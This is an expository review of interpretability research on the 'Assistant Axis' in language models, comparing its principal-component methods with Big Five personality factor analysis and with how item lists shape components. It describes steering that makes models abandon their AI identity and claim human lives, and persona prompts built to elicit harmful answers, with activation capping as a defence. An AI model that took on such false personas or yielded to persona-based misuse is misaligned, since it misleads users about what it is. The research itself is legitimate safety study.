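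### Why the team switched to a contrast vector

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues didn't use the first component. They defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation (default Assistant) − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this vector and the first component is above 0.71 in all three models, which means the angle between them is less than about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so these two vectors are clearly related, but their directions still differ noticeably.

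The team recommends the contrast vector because the first component may not have the same meaning in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant was not at one end of it. This exception is also evidence against the idea that the list of roles alone produces the first component, since a component that came only from the list should have appeared in Llama 3.1 too.

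After the switch to a contrast vector, finding the Assistant at one end of the axis is no longer a discovery, because the vector is constructed that way. The vector also doesn't show that this is the main way in which a model's characters differ. A psychologist would be making the equivalent switch if they stopped factor-analysing ratings and subtracted one group's average rating from another's. When Lu and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, their abstract no longer called the axis the leading component of persona space.

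The contrast vector still depends on the list of roles, because it subtracts the average role, but it doesn't need the whole list. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions drawn at random from the originals. Their vector had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as high as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. A random ninth of the roles is therefore enough, though it will share whatever slant the full list has.

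The language of the texts made much more difference. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and extracted an axis in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. The axes from two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between Swahili and English. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception at 0.621, even though a Chinese company developed the model.

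### Steering and capping

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near its Assistant end, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*. Models usually still identify as an AI when they play these roles. The team gave each model a role, asked it questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and steered it away from the Assistant end. Steering made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama took on both about equally often.

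Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role, and Qwen sometimes did too. For example, Gemma in the role of a judge wrote that it was the gavel.

The team also steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1, using axes extracted from the post-trained versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the team had them continue openings such as "My job is to", with 400 continuations for each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more continuations about being a therapist or consultant and fewer about having a spiritual calling. This is better evidence than the matching components that the axes originate in pre-training, because the base models generated the text themselves.

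Continuations of "I would describe myself as" also shifted towards agreeableness. Gemma's continuations mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, and Llama's mentioned fewer traits connected with openness. The team had told the model that sorted the continuations to use a short set of categories that included agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, so these results don't show that the Big Five exist inside a language model.

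Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore devised activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. An activation at position 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. An activation at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, and the formula adds 2v, which moves it to 5.

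The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts written to misuse a model by giving it a harmful character (Anthropic's own summary gives roughly 50). Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Capping along the first component worked less well. The team chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the figures are probably a little too favourable.

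The threshold doesn't carry over to other languages. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default state in 31 languages with a threshold calibrated in English, and found it above the threshold only in English. In the other 30, the cap would also change the model's ordinary answers.

The further a role moved Qwen from the Assistant, the more often Qwen gave harmful answers later in the conversation, but the correlation was moderate. For example, *angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon was notably harmful.

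### From differences among people to a mechanism in one

A Big Five factor summarises differences among many people. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that factor analysis gives no support for treating a factor such as extraversion as something inside a person that makes her talk at parties.

Borsboom and colleagues consider the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. Psychologists who fit a factor model to intelligence tests can conclude that differences in intelligence between groups of people cause differences in their average scores, but not that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers. A cause has to vary along with its effect, and in the model Einstein's intelligence is a constant. According to Borsboom and colleagues, saying that he would have scored lower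 if he had been less intelligent only restates the comparison between people, because it means that a less intelligent person in his place would have scored lower.

They then imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This description of how he reached the answer does not include general intelligence. Another person with the same score might have used a different process.

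Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated a population in which each person's responses varied over time according to that person's own factor structure. When they analysed the whole population at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, although it was wrong for most of the individuals. In a 1998 study of the five-factor model, Borkenau and Ostendorf found substantial discrepancies between how people differ from one another and how one person varies over time. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a highly stable trait might exist only at the level of the population, and they find it embarrassing that psychologists can't say which of their constructs are like this.

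Weinberger objected in 2015 to the idea of a cause that operates only between people, arguing that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* and credited him with spelling out the strong assumptions that latent variable models require. The dispute is about what to call a cause, and on either view a psychologist cannot infer a mechanism from a table of ratings alone.

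Lu and colleagues are better placed, because every row of their table comes from one network. The nearest equivalent in psychology is Cattell's P-technique, in which a researcher measures one person many times and factor-analyses how that person varies. The Assistant Axis study contains three such case studies, one per model. The first component is very similar across the three models, and the third is much less so. One might object that the proper counterpart of a person is the character, not the network. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the best candidates for a mind in a language model are two kinds of persona and the model as it runs in a single conversation. If they are right, the axis again describes differences among individuals, but unlike people, these individuals all run on the same weights.

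Because each row averages up to 1,200 answers, the components describe average differences between roles. Activations within one conversation might vary along quite different directions. Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space accounted for between 19 and 34 per cent of the variance in activations in 18,777 ordinary chatbot answers. They attribute the rest mainly to content and syntax.

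They also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant in conversations about code and mostly did so in conversations about writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change from the previous answer (0.10). A model's position on the axis therefore varies within a single conversation. Running principal component analysis on the turns of conversations and comparing the results with the role components would show whether this is one of the main ways a conversation varies.

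Borsboom and colleagues make an exception for height. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man without them, so a change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between people. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. Steering changes a language model's position on the axis, as platform shoes change a person's height. By the same standard, a model steered to a position on the axis should behave like a model prompted to that position. At moderate steering strengths it roughly does, since it claims a name, a birthplace and a career, much as it would when fully playing a role. At high strengths it behaves differently. Qwen prayed to the god of the code when steered, which a model prompted to be a debugger doesn't do.

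### Effective directions and the model's own variables

Many directions do not reliably change a model's behaviour when used for steering, so it is meaningful when one does. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, extracted vectors for 67 behaviours in three small models and had a judge model score the steered answers from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, and 15 to 20 of the extracted vectors per model did not reliably change the behaviour they were extracted for.

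Steering one behaviour usually changes others too. On average, 22 to 33 other behaviours changed significantly. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variance in these effects. When Ong and colleagues scored the same behaviours in answers without steering, the leading pattern explained only 9 to 10 per cent. The main way interventions change a model's behaviour can thus differ from the main way it varies without them. Borsboom and colleagues give a similar warning that variation within a person can differ from variation between people.

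The similarity between two vectors also predicted their effects poorly, explaining at most 23 per cent of the variation. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity is the same in both directions, so no measure of it can capture this difference. Principal component analysis uses only such symmetrical relations, so a map of concept vectors can't by itself predict the effects of steering along them.

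Changing an activation along a direction can even change a model's behaviour when the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation's value along some direction with the value it has for a different input. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for polite text and −1 for rude text, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Polite text is therefore at (1, 0) and rude text at (−1, 0). If researchers give the polite activation the rude one's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1), it moves to (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, so the diagonal looks like the model's politeness variable. Replacing the whole activation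 would have given (−1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports effects of this kind in unmodified models on natural tasks, for interventions that researchers had trained to produce an effect. The Assistant Axis is less exposed to the problem because it is a difference between averages that nobody optimised for its effect on behaviour. Lu and colleagues also intervened in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues considered less prone to the illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites an opposite case from Konrad and colleagues, in which a model's activations reveal how a text frames a moral question, but this information has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

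Even when a model does use a direction, other directions may steer it equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small steering strengths α, a steering vector v changes the model's output by roughly αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect and can't be distinguished by testing the model's behaviour. The argument is sound, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so v and v + u are indistinguishable only if Ju = 0 for every prompt.

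Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They extracted vectors for five traits in two small models and found that adding a random perpendicular direction made a negligible difference, which fits Ong and colleagues' finding that random directions do almost nothing. They also compared vectors extracted as a difference of averages with vectors extracted as a first principal component. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but gave similar results. The reversed component would have been equally valid, but if steering either way gives much the same result, the most likely explanation is that both vectors had little effect at that strength.

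The Assistant Axis provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues found that steering along the first component had much the same effects as steering along the contrast vector, although the two can be up to 45 degrees apart. Yoo and colleagues compared steering along a language's own axis with steering along the English axis in nine languages. Steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English one. All these directions overlap, and the part they share may cause most of the effect. Steering can therefore confirm that an axis points roughly the right way, but it leaves the exact direction quite uncertain.

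## How the list of words or roles determines the components

Which direction principal component analysis puts first depends partly on the list of words or roles. Steering can show that a direction affects a model's behaviour, but not why it came first. Cattell compared the variables in a factor analysis to an electorate that an experimenter can manipulate, and the comparison applies almost literally to principal components.

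### One item, one vote

Write x₁ to xₙ for the concept vectors of the n items, and x̄ for their average. The covariance matrix is

S = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ / (n − 1)

The sum has one term for each item. The variance along a direction a of length 1 is then

aᵀSa = Σ (a · (xᵢ − x̄))² / (n − 1)

The first component is the direction along which the items' squared distances from their average have the largest total. An item twice as far from the average along that direction counts four times as much. The distances come from the model and the texts it processes, but the researcher chooses how many items of each kind to include.

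The psychologist's table works the same way, although its words are columns. The eigenvalue of a component is the sum of its squared correlations with the words, so adding a word for warmth raises the eigenvalue of a warmth component.

Suppose a model represents warmth, competence and arousal (how excited or calm someone is) along three perpendicular directions. A list has 70 words, of which 40 are about warmth, 20 about competence and 10 about arousal. Each word lies at +1 or −1 on its own attribute and at 0 on the other two. Half of each attribute's words are at +1 and half at −1, so the average is zero. The squared distances from the average along the three directions add up to 40, 20 and 10, so warmth accounts for 40/70 of the variance, or 57 per cent. The table shows what happens when the researcher changes the list.

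| Words for warmth, competence, arousal | Warmth | Competence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 10 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 10, 20, 40 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 40, 20, 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, but a researcher would call warmth the main dimension with the first list and arousal with the second. With the third list, they would find no arousal axis.

The model still affects the size of a component. If the arousal words lay at ±2 instead of ±1, ten of them would contribute as much variance as 40 warmth words. A component can therefore be large because the model separates some items widely or because the list has many items that differ along it, and the percentage of variance doesn't show which.

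The third row also bears on an argument in the Assistant Axis study. Lu and colleagues concede that their set of roles is "likely incomplete", but they take the fact that a few dimensions explain most of the variation as a sign that they have captured important components. In the example, the first two components explain 86 per cent of the variance when the list includes the arousal words and 100 per cent when it omits them. Gaps in a list can make a space look simpler, so a small number of dimensions is not evidence that the list is nearly complete.

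### Two groups on one list

Some lists fall into groups, such as human and non-human characters. Suppose a share p of the items lies at distance d from all the others. Put the others at 0 and the group at d. The average is then pd, so the group is (1 − p)d away from it and the others are pd away. The variance between the groups is

p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

If the group makes up half the list, this is 0.25d². If it makes up 5 per cent, it is 0.0475d², less than a fifth as much. To have the same effect, the smaller group would have to be about 2.3 times as far away.

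Suppose human and non-human characters are 4 units apart, and the largest difference within each kind has a variance of 1. If half the roles are non-human, the contrast between the two kinds has a variance of 4 and is the first component. If one role in twenty is non-human, the contrast has a variance of 0.76 and is the second component. In the Assistant Axis study, the roles at one end of Llama's first component include *ghost*, *wraith* and *leviathan*. Their prominence may depend partly on how many such characters the researchers and Claude put on the list.

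The same study also has a split between fully played vectors and partly played ones, in which the model still calls itself an AI. Gemma's 448 vectors include at least 173 of each kind, so the smaller group makes up at least 39 per cent of the table, and p(1 − p) is at least 0.237, out of a maximum of 0.25. The corresponding minimum is 0.241 for Qwen and 0.197 for Llama. At least in Gemma and Qwen, the mix of vectors therefore gives the contrast between keeping and dropping the AI identity nearly as much weight as a two-group contrast can have.

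How much variance this adds depends on the distance between the two kinds of vector, which Lu and colleagues don't report. The claim that the split shaped their first component is therefore an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has shown it to be true. Their appendices repeat the analysis with traits and compare the first component with the contrast vector, but they don't rerun the analysis on the fully role-played vectors alone or with a different share of non-human roles.

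The split between partly and fully played vectors could make the first component similar to the contrast vector. If the partly played vectors lie between the default Assistant and the fully played roles, as one would expect, then the split points roughly along the Assistant Axis. Two other results suggest that the split doesn't fully explain the first component. The trait vectors have no such split, yet their first component still has Assistant-like traits at one end. Llama probably has the fewest partly played vectors, but roles load on its first component much as they do in the other two models.

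### Near-synonyms

Adding a near-synonym to a list is much like entering the same word twice. In a comment on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Colin DeYoung reported a factor analysis in which 700 people from a community sample were rated on 395 common adjectives. He had started with 525 and removed those that seemed purely evaluative (*awful*), physical (*tall*), demographic (*rich*) or external (*lucky*). He found the usual five factors. The words with the highest loadings on Agreeableness were *kind-hearted*, *warm-hearted*, *warm*, *kind*, *friendly* and *caring*. More than 90 of the adjectives loaded most highly on Agreeableness, compared with about 40 on Extraversion.

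Whether this is a flaw depends on why the list has so many words for kindness. Saucier and Goldberg's premise that attributes with more words matter more is a reason to keep the extra words, whereas Cattell merged them. Neither approach is obviously right for English, but the premise doesn't apply to a list of roles that researchers drew up with a chatbot. For example, *swarm*, *hive* and *egregore* all name a kind of group mind and are at the same end of the second component in Qwen and Llama, but having three such roles on the list isn't evidence that group minds matter in daily life.

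Geng and colleagues checked whether near-synonyms explained the match between their model and human ratings. They linked any two scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, in either direction, and excluded every pair connected by a chain of these links. This removed 15,297 of the 73,920 pairs and lowered the match from 0.765 to 0.708, so most of the match doesn't come from synonyms.

The same numbers show how repetitive the inventory is. For the links to remove that many pairs, at least one chain must connect more than 80 of the 385 scales. The team left out these pairs only when comparing the two matrices. The principal component analysis used all the scales, so scales that repeat one another still count separately in the shares of variance its components explain.

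### Centring and the direction of a scale

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average item, which removes whatever all the items share. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe an extreme case. Suppose researchers have many pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair shows a behaviour and the other doesn't, and the activations in every pair differ by the same vector v. The average difference is v, which is what the researchers want. But principal component analysis of the differences finds no first component, because subtracting the average from each difference leaves zero.

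Real differences vary, so the analysis returns a component, but it may be the wrong one. Im and Li compared steering with the average difference to steering with the component on seven behaviours in a small Llama chat model, and the average worked better on all seven. On questions about corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction, the model gave the intended answer 90 per cent of the time when steered with the average and 68 per cent when steered with the component.

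Small changes to the method avoid the problem. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has an option that centres each pair on its own midpoint. In the extreme case, the two members of a pair then lie at +v/2 and −v/2, and the first component is v. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. The differences then average roughly zero, so centring does not remove v.

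Centring also matters for lists of roles. If every vector came from a fully played role, subtracting the average would remove any effect that all role-playing has on the model's activations. Lu and colleagues also included vectors from partly played roles, so some of that effect probably remains.

The random signs work because reversing a difference turns x into −x, which changes the result only if the analysis is centred. Without centring, the item contributes the same matrix, xxᵀ, with either sign.

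With centring, reversing scales can change which component comes first, even if the researcher adds or removes none. If the researcher treats the 70 words of the earlier example as 70 scales and turns all 40 warmth scales to point towards warmth, the average position of the 70 scales along warmth rises from zero to 40/70, or 0.57. The variance along warmth (dividing by n for simplicity) therefore falls from 0.57 to 0.57 − 0.57², or about 0.24. Competence, which is still balanced, has a variance of 0.29, so it becomes the first component.

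In practice, this made little difference for Geng and colleagues. Their average vector is only 6.8 per cent as long as a typical scale's vector, presumably because the quiz puts similar poles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Subtracting it changed the match with human ratings only in the fourth decimal place. It is less clear whether this matters for the 240 traits in the Assistant Axis study, where each vector points towards the word on the list. Replacing *calm* with *agitated* on such a list would nearly reverse the vector for that item.

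Centring also removes a dimension. The centred vectors add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the rest, and n items can give at most n − 1 components. Three roles always lie in a plane, however complicated the model is. The 385 scales can give at most 384 components after centring, in a space with 3,584 coordinates, so the analysis can find no variation along at least 3,200 perpendicular directions. Lu and colleagues count as many role components as vectors for each model, but the last component must have zero variance.

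### Boxes and metal blocks

Nobody knows the true dimensions of personality, so it is hard to tell whether an analysis has found them. Thurstone therefore tried factor analysis on boxes, which have a known length, width and height. He made up 20 boxes and calculated 20 measures from their dimensions, such as squares, logarithms and sums. He extracted three factors, which matched the three dimensions only after he rotated them.

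Thurstone later repeated the exercise with real boxes, as R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* describes. His laboratory measured thirty boxes, and he listed 26 "arbitrary score functions" of length x, width y and height z, including xy, x/y and 2x + 2y. He wanted to show that the pattern of loadings stays the same across data sets.

The functions were less arbitrary than Thurstone suggested. If you swap length and width throughout the list, you get the same 26 functions. Each of the three dimensions appears in exactly 17 of them, and no function depends on anything besides those dimensions. Cattell and his co-workers later did similar studies with balls and cups of coffee. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* points out that each of these studies was a single demonstration. They show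 that the method can recover known dimensions from a favourable list, but not that it usually does.

In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) gave an example in which the method failed. The fictional Tom Swift works for a metals company and has to classify 63 rectangular blocks, seven from each of nine metals. He knows some factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. His staff measure 11 properties of each block: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. Length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound determine the other six.

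Swift runs a principal component analysis, keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, and rotates them. He gets three factors, which account for about 90 per cent of the variance, and names them as follows:

- **Compactness:** thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length
- **Intensity:** density and cost per pound
- **Shortness:** length, diagonal and cross-sectional area

There are five underlying variables but only three factors, and only length comes close to having a factor of its own. The result still looks like a success by the usual standards, since the three factors summarise almost everything and no measure loads highly on two of them.

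The choice of blocks and measures explains much of the failure. Armstrong drew the dimensions at random but required each block to be at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide, so the three dimensions were correlated. Eight of the 11 measures depend only on size and shape. Only one measure depends on cost per pound, which was correlated with density across the nine metals.

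When Swift keeps four factors, thickness, width and length each get their own, but density and cost still share one. Armstrong says that this solution looks reasonable to anyone who already knows the answer, but that Swift has no theory and so no reason to prefer it.

Swift then has his staff add more properties of the metals, such as hardness, melting point and reflectivity. The blocks are the same, but he now gets five factors, which he names, with difficulty, Impressiveness, Cohesiveness, Intensity, Transference and Length. Cross-sectional area moves from the factor with length to the one with volume, and specific heat joins density and cost. Most of the new factors, like most of the new measures, concern the metals.

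Preacher and MacCallum's "Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine" is a reply. It blames the package of default choices that Swift followed, known as Little Jiffy, and argues that researchers who choose their methods more carefully get better results. This is partly right, because even Swift's own data yielded the three dimensions of the blocks once he kept a fourth factor. But a factor has to explain why several measures correlate, and only one of Swift's measures depended on cost, so even a better method could not have found a separate factor for cost without more measures of it.

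### What a list cannot do

The components of a set of concept vectors depend on the model as well as on the list of items. If every item has the same value along some direction, the variance in that direction is zero, however many items there are. For example, if a model represented warm and cold characters identically, a list with 400 words for warmth would still not produce a warmth axis, apart from any noise in the vectors. *Factor Analysis* (2004), an encyclopedia entry, cites the psychometrician Stanley Mulaik for the view that components are "statistical artifacts unique to the set of observed variables determining them", which goes too far for concept vectors.

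A researcher can therefore hide an axis completely by leaving out its words, but can't produce one from vectors that don't differ. The choice of items can also enlarge an axis only so far, because the variance between two groups at distance d is at most d²/4, whatever their shares of the list. So if an axis appears, the items differ along it, even if the difference comes from the texts and has little to do with the trait, but an axis may be missing only because the list lacks the right words. The order of the components and their percentages of variance depend most on how many items of each kind the list contains.

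Some results depend much less on the list than components do. The angle between the raw vectors for *warm–cold* and *kind–cruel* is the same whatever other scales the researcher adds. Geng and colleagues used such pairwise relations for their comparison with human ratings, so a different list would change which pairs they averaged over but not the relation within any pair. When they removed the first component from every vector and rebuilt the matrix, its correlation with the human matrix was still 0.61, so the first component does not explain all of the match.

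A list can, however, combine two real differences into one axis. Suppose warmth and competence are perpendicular in the model, but every warm character on the list is incompetent and every cold one competent. The items then lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the only component runs diagonally between them, mixing warmth with incompetence. Something similar could happen with ghosts and wraiths, which aren't human and also tend to speak dramatically. Robots aren't human either, but Llama's third component puts *robot* at the same end as *mathematician*. A list with more robots and fewer ghosts would probably make it easier to separate being non-human from being theatrical.

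## What happened to the human factors when the word list changed

If the list partly determines the axes, a different list should give different ones. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly unintentionally, because each team chose its words by its own rule. Some kept insults or words for moods, talents or looks, and others excluded them. Comparisons between teams are usually hard to interpret because the raters, and often the language, changed along with the words. Two studies allow cleaner comparisons. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, used one list for seven sets of ratings and then compared it with older lists. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, kept the raters the same and changed the list.

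### Cattell's list and a more representative one

Peabody and Goldberg took their list from *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives* (Peabody, 1987). Peabody had sorted 571 trait terms by meaning and chosen pairs of opposites to represent the groups, which gave 57 scales, such as bold–timid and thorough–careless. In Oregon, 157 students rated themselves on the scales. At Swarthmore College, 126 students rated themselves, someone they liked and someone they didn't.

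Cattell's set of 35 variables is about 60 per cent as long. If it had covered personality in the same proportions, it would have had about seven variables for Conscientiousness and impulse control instead of two, six for intellect instead of one or two, and two for Emotional Stability instead of six. Two of those six, *neurotic* and *hypochondriacal*, are not everyday trait words.

The table gives the percentage of variance each factor explained with three word lists. In every row, people rated others, including some they disliked.

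| List | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Intellect or Culture | Emotional Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell's 35 variables (average of eight samples) | 17 | 8 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Peabody's 57 scales | 23 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Goldberg's 133 groups of synonyms | 21 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The two newer lists agree closely, and Cattell's differs from them roughly as the number of variables it has for each factor predicts. It has too few for Conscientiousness, which is smaller, and too many for Emotional Stability, which is three times as large. Extraversion is also larger with Cattell's list, but the number of variables doesn't explain this, so other differences between the studies must matter too.

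The size of a factor depends on the mix of people being rated as well as the mix of words. When Swarthmore students rated people they liked, Agreeableness explained 13 per cent of the variance, and when they rated people they disliked, it explained 11 per cent. When Peabody and Goldberg pooled the two sets of ratings, it explained 23 per cent, because the pooled ratings include the large difference in warmth between liked and disliked people.

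The word list also affects what the fifth factor means. Peabody and Goldberg distinguish words for controlled intellect, such as *reflective* and *perceptive*, from words for expressive intellect, such as *curious* and *imaginative*. The factor can look like Culture if the list has neither kind, and like Openness if it has mainly expressive words. If the list has both, the factor usually looks like Intellect. In 14 of the 16 data sets where they could check, both kinds of word tended to load most highly on the same factor. The disagreement over Factor V that embarrassed Goldberg is therefore largely about which words belong on the list.

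### Putting the evaluative words back

In 1987 Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller abandoned the rule against evaluative words. They split an abridged dictionary into about sixty 25-page sections and picked seven or eight pages at random from each. From each chosen page they took the first personality adjective that fit the phrases "tends to be" and "is often". This gave 400 terms, including moods and evaluations, on which 585 students rated themselves. Tellegen and Waller tried solutions with 5 to 20 factors and judged seven to be the most meaningful, a result that became known as the Big Seven. Five of the factors roughly matched the Big Five. The two new ones were Positive Valence, with words such as *outstanding* and *important*, and Negative Valence, with words such as *evil* and *vicious*.

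Almagor, Tellegen and Waller repeated the study in Hebrew and in 1995 reported that their findings supported the Big Seven. Saucier found the match modest. None of the seven expected groups supplied as many as half the words in any Hebrew factor. He thought the factor they called Positive Valence looked more like Intellect, and nothing corresponded to the Big Seven's version of Openness. A Spanish study matched the Big Seven better, with a clear Positive Valence factor and a weaker Negative Valence factor.

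Saucier blamed the way the teams had sampled their dictionaries. Familiar words for describing people are concentrated on a few pages, such as those for words beginning with *self-* or *un-*, so taking one word per page leaves most of them out. It also picks up rare words like *rhadamanthine*. It was reasonable to start including evaluative words, but sampling by page was a poor way to choose them.

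He therefore drew a new list. He started with more than 3,300 adjectives, including evaluations and words for appearance, and had students and local residents rate how often people use each one to describe a person. He kept the 500 most familiar. Fifteen graduate students then sorted these into categories:

- 183 social evaluations, such as *admirable*
- 89 dispositions, such as *stubborn*
- 85 temporary states, such as *exhausted*
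- 38 words for physical appearance, such as *skinny*
- 105 words that fewer than half the judges put in any one category

So the largest category is one that Norman had removed. If frequent use is a sign of importance, as lexical researchers assume, leaving these words out is hard to justify.

Seven hundred adults rated themselves on all 500 words, and 201 students each rated someone they knew well. Saucier then analysed the ratings for four sets of these words. With 252 words that can describe a disposition, or with 239 words for dispositions and states, the Big Five appeared and further factors were less stable. With all 500 words, or the 455 left after he removed those about physical appearance, he preferred seven factors. The sixth was Attractiveness, with words such as *beautiful* and *glamorous*, and the seventh resembled Negative Valence.

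Adding moods therefore changed little, and adding evaluations brought in new factors without removing the old ones. But these categories overlap with the Big Five. Saucier's judges classified the standard words for Emotional Stability as states more often than as dispositions, and those for Agreeableness more often as social evaluations. Someone who applied Norman's rule strictly could have removed many of the words for two of the five factors before collecting any ratings.

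Positive Valence disappeared as a separate factor in Saucier's analysis. His list had 14 words that earlier studies had tied to Positive Valence. Nine of them, including *exceptional* and *outstanding*, loaded most highly on Intellect, and the other five, including *impressive*, loaded most highly on Attractiveness. He concluded that some of the Big Seven lists had too few words for intellect and looks, so words of general praise had formed their own factor.

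The seventh factor is also doubtful. Its words include *evil* and *good-for-nothing*, but also *homeless* and *blind*, which aren't insults. Few people say any of these words apply to them, and such lopsided answers can correlate for statistical reasons. The factor was also missing from the self-ratings when Saucier skipped a step that adjusts for how each person uses the rating scale.

### How stable the new factors were

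Saucier tested stability in two ways. He split the words of each selection into random halves, analysed each half separately, and correlated people's scores on the matching factors. This is a direct test of dependence on the list, because the two halves follow the same rule but have no words in common. He also compared the self-ratings with the ratings of acquaintances, using Tucker's coefficient of congruence. If a word has loading xᵢ on a factor in one study and yᵢ on a factor in the other, then

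congruence = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

The coefficient is calculated like a correlation, but without subtracting the averages first. By convention, a value of 0.85 is a fair match, and a value above 0.95 means the factors are practically the same.

| Selection and number of factors | Correlation between halves of the list | Congruence between self-ratings and acquaintance ratings |
|---|---|---|
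| All 500 words, three factors | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All 500 words, five factors | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| All 500 words, seven factors | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 239 dispositions and states, three factors | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 239 dispositions and states, five factors | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 239 dispositions and states, seven factors | 0.58 | 0.67 |

None of these congruences reaches 0.85, though a sample of 201 acquaintance ratings is small for so many words. With all 500 words, seven factors are more stable than five only in the comparison between samples. So the evidence for exactly seven factors is weaker than for the first three.

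Saucier also reports that three factors from different selections correlated at 0.95 or more within each sample. But the selections overlap heavily, because the shorter lists are subsets of the 500 words. The correlations between halves, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across all four selections, are a better indication of how much the three factors depend on the particular words.

### Ability words and a sixth factor

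Studies in other languages used different rules for choosing words. Dutch, Italian and Hungarian teams chose adjectives that judges thought fitted phrases such as "X is … by nature", and apparently kept few words for ability. All three teams found the first four of the Big Five, but their fifth factors differed. The Dutch factor included words like *critical* and *rebellious*, the Italian one was about unconventionality, and the Hungarian team named theirs Integrity. German, Czech and English researchers included more words for talent and ability, and their fifth factor was Intellect.

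These comparisons changed the language as well as the rule for selecting words. But Dutch and German are closely related, so the rule probably explains more of the difference between their fifth factors than the language does. The Hungarian data also support this, because Intellect appeared alongside Integrity when the team kept six factors instead of five.

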